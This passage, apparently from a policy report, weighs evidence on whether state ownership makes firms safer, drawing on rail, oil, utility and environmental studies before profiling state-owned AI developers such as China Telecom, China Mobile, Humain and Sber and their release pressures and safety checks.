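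The high-speed network has not had another collision on the scale of Wenzhou. In June 2022 a high-speed train hit debris from a landslide in Guizhou province and derailed, killing the driver. Passengers made 3.855 billion trips on Chinese railways of all kinds in 2023, according to the Ministry of Transport's *2023年铁道统计公报*.

The record is good partly because high-speed rail was already safe compared with Chinese roads. Gerald Ollivier, a World Bank specialist, told Osnos in 2012 that 40 people had died on high-speed trains in four years, as many as died on the roads in five or six hours. Japan's record was much better, with one passenger killed in 47 years, after being caught in a door.

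A rough calculation suggests that the risk of a major collision has fallen. China had 9,676 kilometres of high-speed line in June 2011 and more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Even if the whole 2011 network had been open for four years before the crash, the network would have accumulated more than eleven times as many kilometre-years of service since then. If the risk per kilometre-year had stayed constant, the chance that the only major collision would come so early was less than one in twelve. The calculation cannot separate the effect of the new regulator from the effects of better equipment and more experienced staff.

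China also kept building quickly. Lawrence, Bullock and Liu report in *China's High-Speed Rail Development* that the country built 25,000 kilometres of dedicated high-speed line in about a decade, more than in the rest of the world combined. A state can therefore pursue an ambitious construction target and still improve its safety record, at least after a disaster has made further accidents politically damaging.

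The speed cuts of August 2011 support the dampening hypothesis because the state accepted slower journeys for safety, but it did so only after 40 deaths that it had failed to keep quiet. A cut announced in April 2011, three months before the crash, is better evidence of caution. Sheng announced that the top speed would fall from 350 to 300 km/h, largely because of concern that corruption had made new lines less safe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The ministry still kept the anniversary date for opening the Beijing–Shanghai line.

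## What studies of many firms find on efficiency, risk and compliance

The Wenzhou crash is well documented because 40 people died in it. Nobody publishes an investigation of a state railway that tests its signals and runs without incident, so famous cases can make state ownership look more dangerous than it is. Studies that compare hundreds or thousands of companies reduce this problem, but they measure safety less directly than an accident investigation does. They must also account for differences between the kinds of company that states and private investors own.

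### Selection effects

*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) uses data on listed companies in 44 countries. The state controlled about 38 percent of the telecom companies and 29 percent of the utilities, but less than 2 percent of the healthcare companies.

This can mislead. Suppose that every 100 mines have 10 serious accidents a year and every 100 phone companies have one, whoever owns them. The state owns 80 mines and 20 phone companies, and private investors own 20 mines and 80 phone companies. The state's companies will have about 8.2 accidents a year and the private ones 2.8. State ownership looks about three times as dangerous, although it makes no difference. This is a selection effect, a gap between two groups that comes from how their members ended up in them.

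Comparing companies within one industry helps but does not remove the problem, because governments may keep the companies that investors do not want or take over those that are failing. China's coal industry in the early 2000s shows how such a comparison can mislead. According to the record of a 2004 U.S. Congress hearing, more than 6,000 Chinese miners died in 2003, and most fatal accidents happened in small private mines. The government had some control over safety standards in large state-owned mines and almost none in the small ones. The state mines were probably safer, but they were also bigger and easier to inspect, and national death totals cannot be used to separate these advantages from the effect of ownership.

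### Efficiency of national oil companies

Researchers at Rice University's Baker Institute estimated how much technical efficiency oil companies lose under state ownership. Technical efficiency is a company's output as a share of the most that any company could produce with the same inputs. If the best company with 10,000 employees and a billion barrels of reserves earns $10 billion a year, one that earns $6 billion with the same staff and reserves is 60 percent efficient.

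Hartley, Medlock and Eller, in *Efficiency of National Oil Companies (NOCs) and some implications for GOM exploration*, used data on 78 oil companies from 2002 to 2004. They treated revenue as the output, and employees, oil reserves and gas reserves as the inputs. One of their methods estimates an equation of this form, with an adjustment for each year's prices:

ln(revenue) = a + b₁ ln(employees) + b₂ ln(oil reserves) + b₃ ln(gas reserves) + v − u

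The term v stands for chance, including errors in the data, and u is the company's inefficiency, which cannot be negative. Efficiency is e⁻ᵘ, so a company with u = 0 is fully efficient and one with u = 0.5 is about 61 percent efficient. Another method assumes no particular equation and compares each company with the best performers in the data. The two methods rank the companies similarly, with a correlation of 0.70.

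The Baker Institute's *The Changing Role of National Oil Companies in International Energy Markets* (2007) reports that a fully state-owned oil company was about 60 to 65 percent as efficient as a private international one. If it also sold fuel at subsidised prices, it was only 35 percent as efficient as a comparable private company without that duty.

The data behind these scores vary widely, even among state companies.

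| Company | State's share | Revenue per employee | Revenue per barrel of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pemex | 100% | $506,000 | $4.01 |
| Petrobras | 32% | $773,000 | $3.39 |
| Statoil (now Equinor) | 71% | $1,910,000 | $10.85 |
| Saudi Aramco | 100% | $2,261,000 | $0.40 |
| Average of five private majors | 0% | $2,865,000 | $15.28 |

Saudi Aramco earned almost as much per employee as Shell, one of the five majors, but Shell earned more than 50 times as much per barrel of reserves (including gas, converted to barrels of oil equivalent). A country with many decades of oil in the ground has good reasons not to sell it all quickly, yet the method counts the unsold oil as an input the company is failing to use.

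Fuel subsidies lower the efficiency score in a similar way. Suppose a company sells 100 million barrels a year at $50, for revenue of $5 billion. If the government makes it sell half of them at home for $10, its revenue falls to $3 billion and its measured efficiency falls by 40 percent. The lost $2 billion was not wasted, since it went to drivers through lower fuel prices.

Hartley and colleagues tested this explanation by adding fuel subsidies and staffing to their equation. Subsidies greatly reduced revenue. Private companies with 10 percent more employees had about 4 percent more revenue, but fully state-owned ones had only about 1 percent more, which suggests that state companies had more staff than they needed. Once the equation accounted for both factors, a larger state share went with less unexplained inefficiency rather than more, possibly because the state companies had better oilfields.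 Hartley and colleagues conclude that governments caused much of the gap by passing oil money to consumers and employees.

They still consider this wasteful because cheap fuel and surplus jobs are poorly targeted ways to help people, and a government could use taxes and direct payments instead. The Baker Institute is more sympathetic, arguing that job training, infrastructure and a secure energy supply have economic value that an efficiency score leaves out. Both can be right, since a policy may be worth having and still cost more than it should.

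The estimates have other weaknesses. They cover only three years, more than two decades ago. The researchers could not measure how easy each company's oil was to extract, and they left out total assets because many state companies did not publish them.

The main problem with using these efficiency scores to judge safety is that precautions can lower them. If an oil company hires 500 more inspectors and its revenue stays the same, its measured efficiency falls. The same would happen to an AI developer that hired more people to test its models, so a low score is not evidence that a state company is careless.

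### Risk-taking

The Baker Institute expects managers of state companies to avoid risk, because officials look for someone to blame when something goes wrong, while many people claim the credit when a project succeeds. China's rules on lifelong liability for losses give managers a similar reason to be cautious.

Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar (2013), in *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking*, studied risk-taking in 381 recently privatised companies in 57 countries, many of them still partly owned by the government. Companies took less risk when the state held a larger stake and more risk when foreign investors did.

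An earlier version, *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (2011), covers 190 companies in 36 countries and explains the measure in detail. It defines risk-taking as the volatility, over four years, of a company's annual profit as a percentage of its assets. It controls for company size, debt, growth, industry and country. An increase in the state's stake from 13 to 65 percent was associated with a fall in volatility from 4.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 58 percent decrease, but the two figures imply 37 percent. Having a current or former politician on the board was associated with a similar fall, from 3.6 to 2.2 points.

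A company can have steady profits without being cautious. More than a quarter of the companies in the 2011 version were utilities, whose customers pay their bills in good years and bad. The study adjusts for industry, but within an industry a government may still keep larger stakes in the companies that face the least competition. Subsidies can also smooth profits. The sample contains only companies that governments had chosen to sell, at least in part, so the result may not apply to those they never put up for sale.

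A soft budget constraint could instead increase risk-taking, since managers who expect a rescue have less to lose from a bad bet. In *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* (2019), Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues report results from privatised banks that they consider consistent with soft budget constraints. State ownership had a stronger effect on risk-taking during the global financial crisis and in countries where state companies dominate the economy. Boubakri and colleagues also report that good institutions and regulation can reduce the distortion.

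Less risk-taking may also mean less research. In *Does post-privatization risk taking translate into more innovation?*, a master's thesis on 246 privatised companies in 19 countries, Patel (2021) found that companies that took more risk innovated more and that state ownership reduced innovation. Petrobras's decades of work on deep-water oil are an exception. A company that tries fewer unusual ideas does not necessarily test its existing products more carefully, and profit volatility does not measure how often a company checks its equipment.

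### Accidents and shareholders

A comparison of two kinds of non-state owner gives more direct evidence on safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), where "public" means listed on a stock exchange, used detailed data on US coal mines. It found that workplace safety became much worse when a listed company owned a mine, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most.

Their evidence suggests that shareholders of listed companies know less than managers about what happens in the mines, while owners of closely held companies have stronger ties to the local community. This fits the multitask problem, because distant shareholders can see output and profit much more easily than how well a mine supports its roof.

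The study is good evidence that commercial pressure can make work more dangerous, but it does not show that a state owner would do better. A minister is usually as far from the coal face as a fund manager, and may be just as interested in output. A government that bought a minority stake in a listed company would also leave most of the existing shareholders in place.

The Baker Institute also raises the concern that a politician who expects to leave office soon may cut a state-owned company's maintenance to free up money now, leaving the damage to a successor. A private shareholder who plans to sell next year should still care about maintenance, because the buyer will pay less for a neglected company. But this is true only if the buyer can see the neglect, and the coal study suggests that outsiders often cannot.

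### Who breaks environmental rules

The most relevant evidence on compliance with safety rules comes from the United States, where public bodies and private companies run similar power plants and water systems under the same laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied compliance with two of these laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used federal records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on about 4,300 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people.

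They compared public and private facilities of the same type, allowing for size, past violations, local income and other differences. The table gives their estimates of how public facilities differed.

| Outcome | Difference at public facilities | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air-quality rules in a year (power plants and hospitals) | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air-quality rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
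| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air-quality breach | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air-quality breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some of these differences look larger than they are. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were in serious breach in a given year, and public ownership raised that probability by only about one percentage point.

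A health violation means that a utility's water contained too much of a contaminant or that the utility did not use the required treatment. Such violations are partly bad luck, because some rivers and wells are dirtier than others. A monitoring violation means that staff failed to take enough samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better test of management, and public utilities did worst on them. They are also the closest match in these studies to an AI developer skipping a required safety test or reporting it late.

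#### Why governments struggle to punish governments

Konisky and Teodoro assume that managers weigh the cost of obeying a rule against the expected cost of breaking it. Obeying costs a public manager more. A private water company can usually recover the price of a new filter by raising what it charges customers, or by asking its price regulator to allow an increase. A public utility needs elected officials to approve higher charges or more spending, and they may refuse for fear of annoying voters.

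A public manager also has less to lose by breaking the rule, because no competitor will take the plant's customers and no share price will fall. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $3 million. A private plant that sees a 40 percent chance of a fine expects to lose $1.2 million without the filter, so it buys one. If a public plant's chance of a fine is a fifth lower, at 32 percent, it expects to lose $960,000 and does not buy one.

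Regulators have their own reasons to be lenient with public utilities. Fines fall on the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can rarely close a utility that is a town's only source of water. Regulators may also see the utility's managers as fellow public servants, and they risk losing a dispute if legislators support the utility. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, lost several court decisions over its Tellico Dam, but Congress eventually exempted the dam from environmental law.

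Most public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data obeyed the rules in most years, and Norwegian prosecutors have pursued Equinor for large sums. The political scientist James Q. Wilson and his co-author Patricia Rachal therefore drew too broad a conclusion in 1977 when they wrote that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

#### How far the results apply

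The public facilities in the study belonged mostly to cities, counties and other local bodies. The national government owned only 15 of the power plants. A national company with good lawyers and access to ministers differs greatly from a town water department with a small budget, although it might resist a regulator even more easily.

When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-quality analysis to all types of large facility, public ownership no longer had a statistically significant effect. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample. In an earlier study of water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded that public and private operators differed little in compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's results contain several differences.

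Selection may also explain part of the gap. Private companies may avoid towns with old pipes and poor customers, leaving those towns to public utilities. The study controls for local poverty and, roughly, for the age of each system, but it does not directly measure the condition of the pipes. The evidence on violations is fairly strong, then, while the evidence on lenient punishment rests mainly on the result for fines.

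### State ownership and environmental scores

Hsu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about state ownership. They compared 3,902 listed companies from 2004 to 2017 and counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25 percent of the votes. Their main measure was an environmental score from 0 to 100 that a data provider compiled from company reports, the media and other sources. It covers efforts to cut emissions, save resources and develop cleaner products.

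Hsu and colleagues found that state-owned companies scored 7.6 points higher than others in the same industry and year, after adjusting for country. The gap fell to 3.3 points when the researchers also adjusted for differences such as size, debt and profitability, so those differences accounted for more than half of the original gap. State-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, although fewer than half of the observations included emissions data.

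Hsu and colleagues tested whether ownership caused the remaining difference by looking at what happened after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, when governments and voters became more worried about environmental risks. Over the next three years, the scores of state-owned companies rose about 3.3 points more than those of other companies, and the effect was stronger among utilities. Scores at state-owned companies also improved after governments moved to the left. Both results suggest that these companies respond to what their owner currently wants, which makes it less likely that the difference exists simply because states happen to own greener firms.

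The effect was also larger in countries with weak environmental regulation. Hsu and colleagues argue that governments there may use their companies to do what regulation fails to do. Using a state-owned AI developer in this way would help a country without effective AI law, if its government wanted caution.

These scores can reward a company for publishing its policies. In China, 73.5 percent of listed central SOEs had issued separate social or environmental reports as of March 2023, compared with 22.5 percent of private listed companies, according to *State owned shareholders participation and environmental social and governance performance of private firms*. A private company that pollutes no more than a state-owned one may therefore score lower because it discloses less.

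The result also varies between countries and studies. In Hsu, Liang and Matos's 2018 version of the research, the advantage was about 4 points in emerging markets and 1.6 points in developed countries, where it was not statistically significant. *The moderating role of economic policy uncertainty*, which covers Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022, found that state ownership was associated with worse environmental performance, especially when economic policy was uncertain. It attributes this to state-owned companies putting off environmental investment until they know what the government will do.

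Konisky and Teodoro's findings do not directly contradict those of Hsu and colleagues. Konisky and Teodoro counted rule violations at mostly local American facilities, while Hsu and colleagues scored the environmental efforts of large listed companies, very few of which are state-owned firms in North America. A company can publish an ambitious climate plan, invest in cleaner products and still fail to report a leak on time.

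### Caution and obedience

Research on profit volatility is about caution with business risks, while the American study is about obedience to rules. A firm can be cautious and still break rules, because the same motive may produce both. A water manager who dislikes asking politicians for money will avoid an expensive and uncertain project, but may also put off buying a filter or hiring a technician to take samples. Customers then face more risk, even though the utility's finances look safe.

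The environmental scores instead measure how far a company adopts its owner's current priorities. After Fukushima, state owners favoured safety and cleaner energy. When China's leaders wanted more power plants and new industries, state companies accepted much lower hurdle rates to build them. In both cases, managers could be confident that the owner would approve.

Because AI is a new technology, a developer can follow every existing rule and still release a dangerous model if no rule yet covers the danger. State ownership might help here, since an owner can ask for care before parliament has passed a law. Once the rules exist, however, the record of American utilities suggests that a regulator should not rely on fines to make a state-owned developer run its tests. The power to block a release would work better, because delaying a model harms the public less than closing a waterworks.

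## State-owned AI developers in China, Saudi Arabia and Russia

China, Saudi Arabia and Russia already control companies that train large language models. So far, the three governments have asked these companies to widen the use of AI, add computing power and depend less on foreign suppliers more than they have asked them to be cautious.

The companies have little else in common. China Telecom and China Mobile are phone operators that sell AI models, called Xingchen and Jiutian respectively. Humain is a young Saudi company that mainly builds data centres, and Sber is Russia's largest bank.

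### What China's "AI+" campaign counts

SASAC, which owns China's non-financial central SOEs, runs a campaign called "AI+" to make those companies build and use AI. *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that SASAC had held special meetings on the campaign two years running and planned a dedicated AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 SASAC's chairman at the time, Zhang Yuzhuo, told the companies to "raise their political stance". SASAC also wanted them to show more urgency and turn research samples into industrial products.

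By January the companies had developed more than 1,000 uses for AI, which SASAC calls application scenarios. In July SASAC published a second batch of the best ones as showcases, along with new datasets and a new version of its open-source community, according to 证券时报's *国务院国资委：将深入推进央企“AI+”专项行动 加快算力基础设施建设*. On September 28, 2026, Dai Xi, head of SASAC's planning bureau, gave journalists the latest totals.

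| What SASAC counts | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Showcase uses | About 100, in 20 sectors |
| High-quality industry datasets | More than 1,000 |
| Models for particular industries | More than 100 |
| Models in the open-source community | More than 30,000 |
| Datasets in the open-source community | 4,000 |
| Developers using the community | More than 30,000 |

In November, *Science and Technology Daily*'s *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* gave the same figures for showcases, datasets and industry models, so they don't show any progress over the autumn.

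Every number in the table rises when a company launches or uploads something and does not fall when a model gives bad advice or staff stop using it. NBN Co's count of premises passed had the same weakness, because it included homes that could not yet get a connection. SASAC does have some evidence of value. The steelmaker Baowu, for example, gains tens of millions of yuan a year from using AI to control a furnace, according to 科技日报. But SASAC's totals do not show how many of the other uses produce gains.

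The campaign includes safety but gives no figure for it. The open-source community has a section for AI safety (the Chinese term also covers security), and Dai promised to balance development and security.

SASAC also wants more computing clusters built on Chinese chips. By June 2026, China Telecom owned 70.8 exaflops of AI computing capacity, including 24.8 added in six months. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The company had four clusters of 10,000 processors each, according to China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

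It is unclear how much, if at all, these totals count towards the annual score SASAC gives each manager. AI spending can help that score indirectly by raising research intensity. The companies also value SASAC's approval enough to advertise it. For example, China Telecom told investors that SASAC had given an A grade to two of its cloud-computing research programmes and selected two of its datasets as exemplary.

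### China Telecom's models and the domestic chip requirement

China Telecom has moved quickly from small models to very large ones. *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described its first published family of models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models followed in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) and *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). The company now calls its newest models Xing.

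| Date of report or launch | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | TeleChat | 3 to 12 billion |
| July 2025 | TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 | Up to 115 billion |
| December 2025 | TeleChat3-MoE | 105 billion to over 1 trillion |
| September 17, 2026 | Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 29 billion |
| December 4, 2026 | Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion |

State ownership has not made China Telecom a slow developer. Its last two launches were eleven weeks apart, and it is already training a trillion-parameter successor.

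China Telecom presents the use of Chinese technology as a main achievement of Xing4.1-Preview. The chips, the software framework and the whole training process were domestic, according to 杨 (2026), *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化*. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from the company's AI laboratory, engineers trained the 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. These processors are good at multiplying large matrices but comparatively weak at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory.

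The engineers therefore shaped the model to suit the chip. They compared a design of 60 layers with one of 45 wider layers. The wider design, which does more of its computation in large matrix multiplications, trained about 10 percent faster. They also had to stop background tasks on the host computers from delaying the processors. This raised training speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 processors and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192, where one delay holds up many more machines.

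BSNL had to wait years for a complete Indian 4G system, whereas Huawei already had working chips and software when China Telecom needed them. Working around the chips' weaknesses still takes engineers' time away from other work, though nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained on American chips. The requirement is only partly SASAC's choice, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) reports that access to foreign computing power tightened again the day before the technical report appeared. A private Chinese developer has the same reason to learn to use Ascend.

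### How the model compares with private rivals

Xing4.1-Preview did well in November 2026 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks. It scored 96.2 on agent tasks, in which a model plans and uses software tools over many steps, and tied for third with Hy3, from the private company Tencent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the private developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, tied for first with 96.6. Xing4.1-Preview was also third in coding with 73.3, ten points ahead of an older DeepSeek Flash model.

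These results put China Telecom close to its private rivals on the tasks tested. But on the agent tasks, all four models scored within half a point of one another near the top of the scale, so that test barely distinguishes them. Xing4.1-Preview also placed third behind "Flash" models, which are lighter and cheaper than a developer's flagship, so the results don't show how far it is from the best private Chinese models.

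China Telecom is competitive with DeepSeek's lighter models but is probably further behind the American leaders. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it estimated that its flagship trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by three to six months in reasoning, according to ForkLog. Both American models have since had successors.

China Telecom is also competing on price. It launched Xing4.1-Preview at a fifth of the list price, according to 信報's *AI丨中電信發布星辰大模型Xing4.1–Preview*. Developers pay 0.3 yuan instead of 1.5 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to the model, and 1.2 yuan instead of 6 for every million it produces. Until December 15, anyone who logs in to the company's platform can also claim a billion free tokens, according to DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*. At list prices, those tokens would cost between 1,500 and 6,000 yuan (about $220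 to $890).

Such offers are ordinary, since private developers discount too. They also fit China Telecom's strategy, which it calls "Token operations". The company tells investors that token use is rising rapidly, and free tokens help raise it whether or not they bring in money.

### Jiutian and the revenue from AI

China Mobile has said less about how good its models are. It says Jiutian has had its own company since July 2025. In the first half of 2026, the group launched Jiutian 4.1, which it describes as a "secure and trusted" model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports that it merged the Jiutian company and research institute into a new department and set up a "Token Office" to promote token business across the group. Its AI assistant, Lingxi, had more than 130 million monthly users, which probably reflects China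 Mobile's billion mobile customers at least as much as the model's quality.

Both companies report large AI businesses, but they define them broadly.

| First half of 2026 | China Telecom | China Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the business | Intelligence Business | AI services |
| What it includes | Computing power, platforms, data, models and applications | Data algorithms, robotics, digital culture, e-commerce and industry services |
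| Revenue | 31.1 billion yuan | 49.3 billion yuan |
| Growth over a year | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Growth in revenue from AI computing | 95.0% | 130.1% |
| Group net profit | 19.6 billion yuan, down 14.9% | 78.9 billion yuan, down 6.3% |

China Mobile's total includes an online shopping business and sports video. It counts the 5.3 billion yuan it earned from AI computing separately, under computing services. China Telecom's figure depends just as much on what it includes. The company reported AI-related revenue of 12.3 billion yuan for 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). Its Intelligence Business earned about five times as much per month in 2026 but grew only 7.1 percent, so nearly all of the difference comes from using a broader category. Neither company's headline figure shows what customers pay for Xingchen or Jiutian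 models alone.

The fast growth is in renting out computing power. A company that rents out processors can earn money from AI while it holds back its own model, so it is under less pressure to release it. China Telecom's token platform offers 142 large models, so the company also depends less on any one of them.

#### Who pays

Both companies fund AI from their phone businesses. China Telecom planned to cut total capital spending by 9.2 percent in 2026, to 73 billion yuan, but to raise spending on AI computing by 26 percent, to about 25.6 billion yuan. Spending on everything else would then fall by about a fifth, from roughly 60 billion yuan to 47 billion.

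The state still wants dividends from its telecom companies. China Telecom raised its half-year payout from 72 to 75 percent of profit, but profit fell so much that the dividend per share dropped 11.4 percent, The Standard reported. The payout totals about 14.7 billion yuan, nearly three times the company's research spending in the same period. China Mobile raised its dividend slightly even as its profit fell. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 was almost 8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile's 9-month profit drops nearly 8%, adds 9 million mobile customers* (2026).

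Part of the fall comes from a change in value-added tax on telecom services, and both companies reported that half-year profit grew on a comparable basis. Neither seems to have a soft budget constraint. A failed model would reduce the profits of a large, cash-rich group. Private shareholders would bear some of the loss, since the state parent's holding vehicle owns 68.67 percent of China Mobile, according to its half-year report. Tencent similarly pays for Hy3 with money from games and advertising. China Telecom also plans to bring strategic investors into its AI subsidiary, and they will presumably want a return.

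The Chinese telecoms therefore have to meet SASAC's political targets as well as commercial ones. At Pemex the two kinds of target conflicted, but at the telecoms, meeting one usually helps to meet the other. A new model adds to the "AI+" totals, shows that domestic chips work and may bring in customers. A manager who delayed its release would disappoint both the government and the sales department.

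### Safety checks before release in China

Chinese law lets the state check public AI services whether or not it owns the developer. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. It also files the service itself with the authorities. TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half* reports that Xingchen's language, speech and multimodal models completed both the registration and the filing, known as "dual recordation".

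For the assessment, a 2024 technical document tells the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them and check that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable. The questions cover banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and, for some uses, unreliable answers. This is a real condition on release, which many countries lack, but the test deals mainly with what a model might write. It was not designed to find out whether an agent with access to a company's computers would misuse them.

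China Telecom reports that it has built a platform to evaluate AI security and a store of approved agent skills, and that the protection for its Xingchen agent is more than 97 percent accurate. Its interim results do not define that figure. If it is the share of attacks blocked, up to 30 in every 1,000 would still get through. The company also announced that its security model had come first in a cybersecurity benchmark, but the benchmark measures skill at security work and is weak evidence that other Xingchen models are safe.

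The technical report on Xing4 has chapters on the model's design, its training and the computing cluster's performance, but none on safety testing. The report is about engineering, so the laboratory may have done safety tests and described them elsewhere or kept them private. China Telecom tried Xing4.1-Preview on a large scale inside the company, using its own agent software. According to DoNews, the trial tested how well the model carried out real tasks. Such a trial can reveal dangerous behaviour, but that was not its stated purpose.

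There is no public sign that China Telecom or China Mobile has held back a model over a safety concern.

### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain on May 12, 2025, the day before US President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh with a delegation of American executives. The company is owned by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The prince, who is also prime minister, chairs both Humain and the fund, whereas a Norwegian minister who wanted Equinor to do something would have to persuade a separate board.

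Aramco, the national oil company, may become a co-owner of Humain. In October 2025 it signed a non-binding agreement with the fund to acquire a "significant minority stake", and the fund would keep a majority. This would add very little private ownership, because the Saudi state and the fund hold about 97.5 percent of Aramco. If Aramco took 30 percent of Humain, Aramco's private shareholders would indirectly own less than 1 percent of Humain. Petrobras's minority investors could elect directors and sue, but Humain would have no investors in a comparable position.

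#### Targets in gigawatts

Humain's best-known targets are for electrical capacity, the usual measure of a data centre's size. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, planned in 2025 to build 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034, and wanted Humain to handle 7 percent of the world's AI computing by 2030. Humain gave revenue much less prominence. It can meet a capacity target without making a profit, just as Pemex can with its target for barrels of oil.

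Humain's initial order from the American chipmaker Nvidia, for 18,000 processors, was small compared with these plans. If each processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the whole order would use 36 megawatts, or 2 percent of the 2030 target.

Humain depends on American partners for most of what it plans to offer. It agreed to a $10 billion plan with the chipmaker AMD for 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, and to an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a plan to make xAI's Grok model available across Saudi Arabia. Humain also invests in AI developers. It led a $900 million funding round for the video company Luma AI and announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. The Saudi state therefore profits when private American developers grow,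 regardless of how Humain's own models perform.

These partnerships also limit the state owner's freedom, because a supplier's government can impose terms that the owner has to accept. Humain needs US government permission to import the best chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. Those conditions are meant to keep the chips away from America's rivals, and they do not require Humain to test its models for danger.

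#### A chatbot in fifteen weeks

Humain released its first widely available product, the chatbot Humain Chat, in Saudi Arabia in August 2025, fifteen weeks after the company's launch. The chatbot used ALLaM 34B, an Arabic-focused model with 34 billion parameters. Humain could release it so quickly because the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, had begun developing ALLaM before Humain existed. In October, Humain presented Humain One, software that lets office workers give instructions in ordinary language instead of opening separate programs.

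ALLaM 34B was far smaller than the largest open models from China at the time. Its selling points were its command of Arabic and its fit with local culture. When the leading developers serve a country's language less well, that country has a good reason to pay for such a model, even one that never leads a general benchmark.

The fund, whose money comes largely from the state's oil wealth, pays for Humain while the company builds capacity. The fund could therefore wait years for a return, as Petrobras's owner did with deep-water oil. But state ownership could also make Humain build faster than customers require, because the prince has publicly announced its planned capacity. Humain is too young for anyone to know how its owner would react to a missed target, and it has not publicly attributed a delay to a safety test. Its behaviour would also be a poor test of commercialization pressure, because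 much of its business is hosting other companies' models and it could postpone its own without much harm to its business.

### Sber and GigaChat

The Russian government owns 50 percent plus one share of Sber, formerly Sberbank, and private investors own the rest. The government bought its stake in 2020 from Russia's central bank, which had both held the stake and regulated the bank. The sale separated those two roles, which Norway also keeps apart, but it did not create a separate regulator for Sber's AI.

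Sber has a clear commercial mandate. It made a record profit of 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024 and paid out half in dividends, in line with its policy. About 390 billion roubles of that went to the state. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov, who needs that money for the budget, has chaired the bank's supervisory board. Sber's strategy for 2024 to 2026 aimed for a return on equity above 22 percent, which would be ambitious for a private bank.

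Sber tries to earn that return partly through AI. It uses models to assess borrowers and answer customers, and it sells GigaChat to businesses. If it spent an extra 100 billion roubles on AI that brought in nothing, the treasury would lose 25 billion in tax, at the 25 percent profit tax rate in force since 2025, and Sber's after-tax profit would fall by 75 billion. Dividends would fall by about 37.5 billion, half of which would have gone to the state, and the bank would retain about 37.5 billion less in capital. Sber could absorb this far more easily than a start-up could, but the state would notice the loss.

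#### Instructions from the president

President Vladimir Putin has also given Sber political tasks. In 2019 he had the bank help draft Russia's national AI strategy, so Sber helped write its own targets, as the Chinese power companies did with their clean-energy goals. A 2024 revision set national goals for 2030 of at least 1 exaflop of supercomputing power for AI, up from 0.073 in 2022, and 60 billion roubles in annual sales of AI services, up from 12 billion. China Telecom's 70.8 exaflops suggests that Russia is far behind, though the two countries may measure calculations differently.

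In December 2024 Putin instructed the government and Sber to work with China on AI. In November 2025, at a conference that Sber organises, he called for Russian-made generative AI and said he wanted AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to the economy by 2030, equal to over 5 percent of Russia's 2024 output.

Sanctions make all this harder. Sber built its supercomputers with Nvidia processors before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it can no longer legally buy new processors from Nvidia. The Russian government wants technological independence partly because Russian companies have lost access to foreign technology such as these processors. Lost access is also a reason for India's and China's policies, to a lesser degree.

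#### Releases and political content

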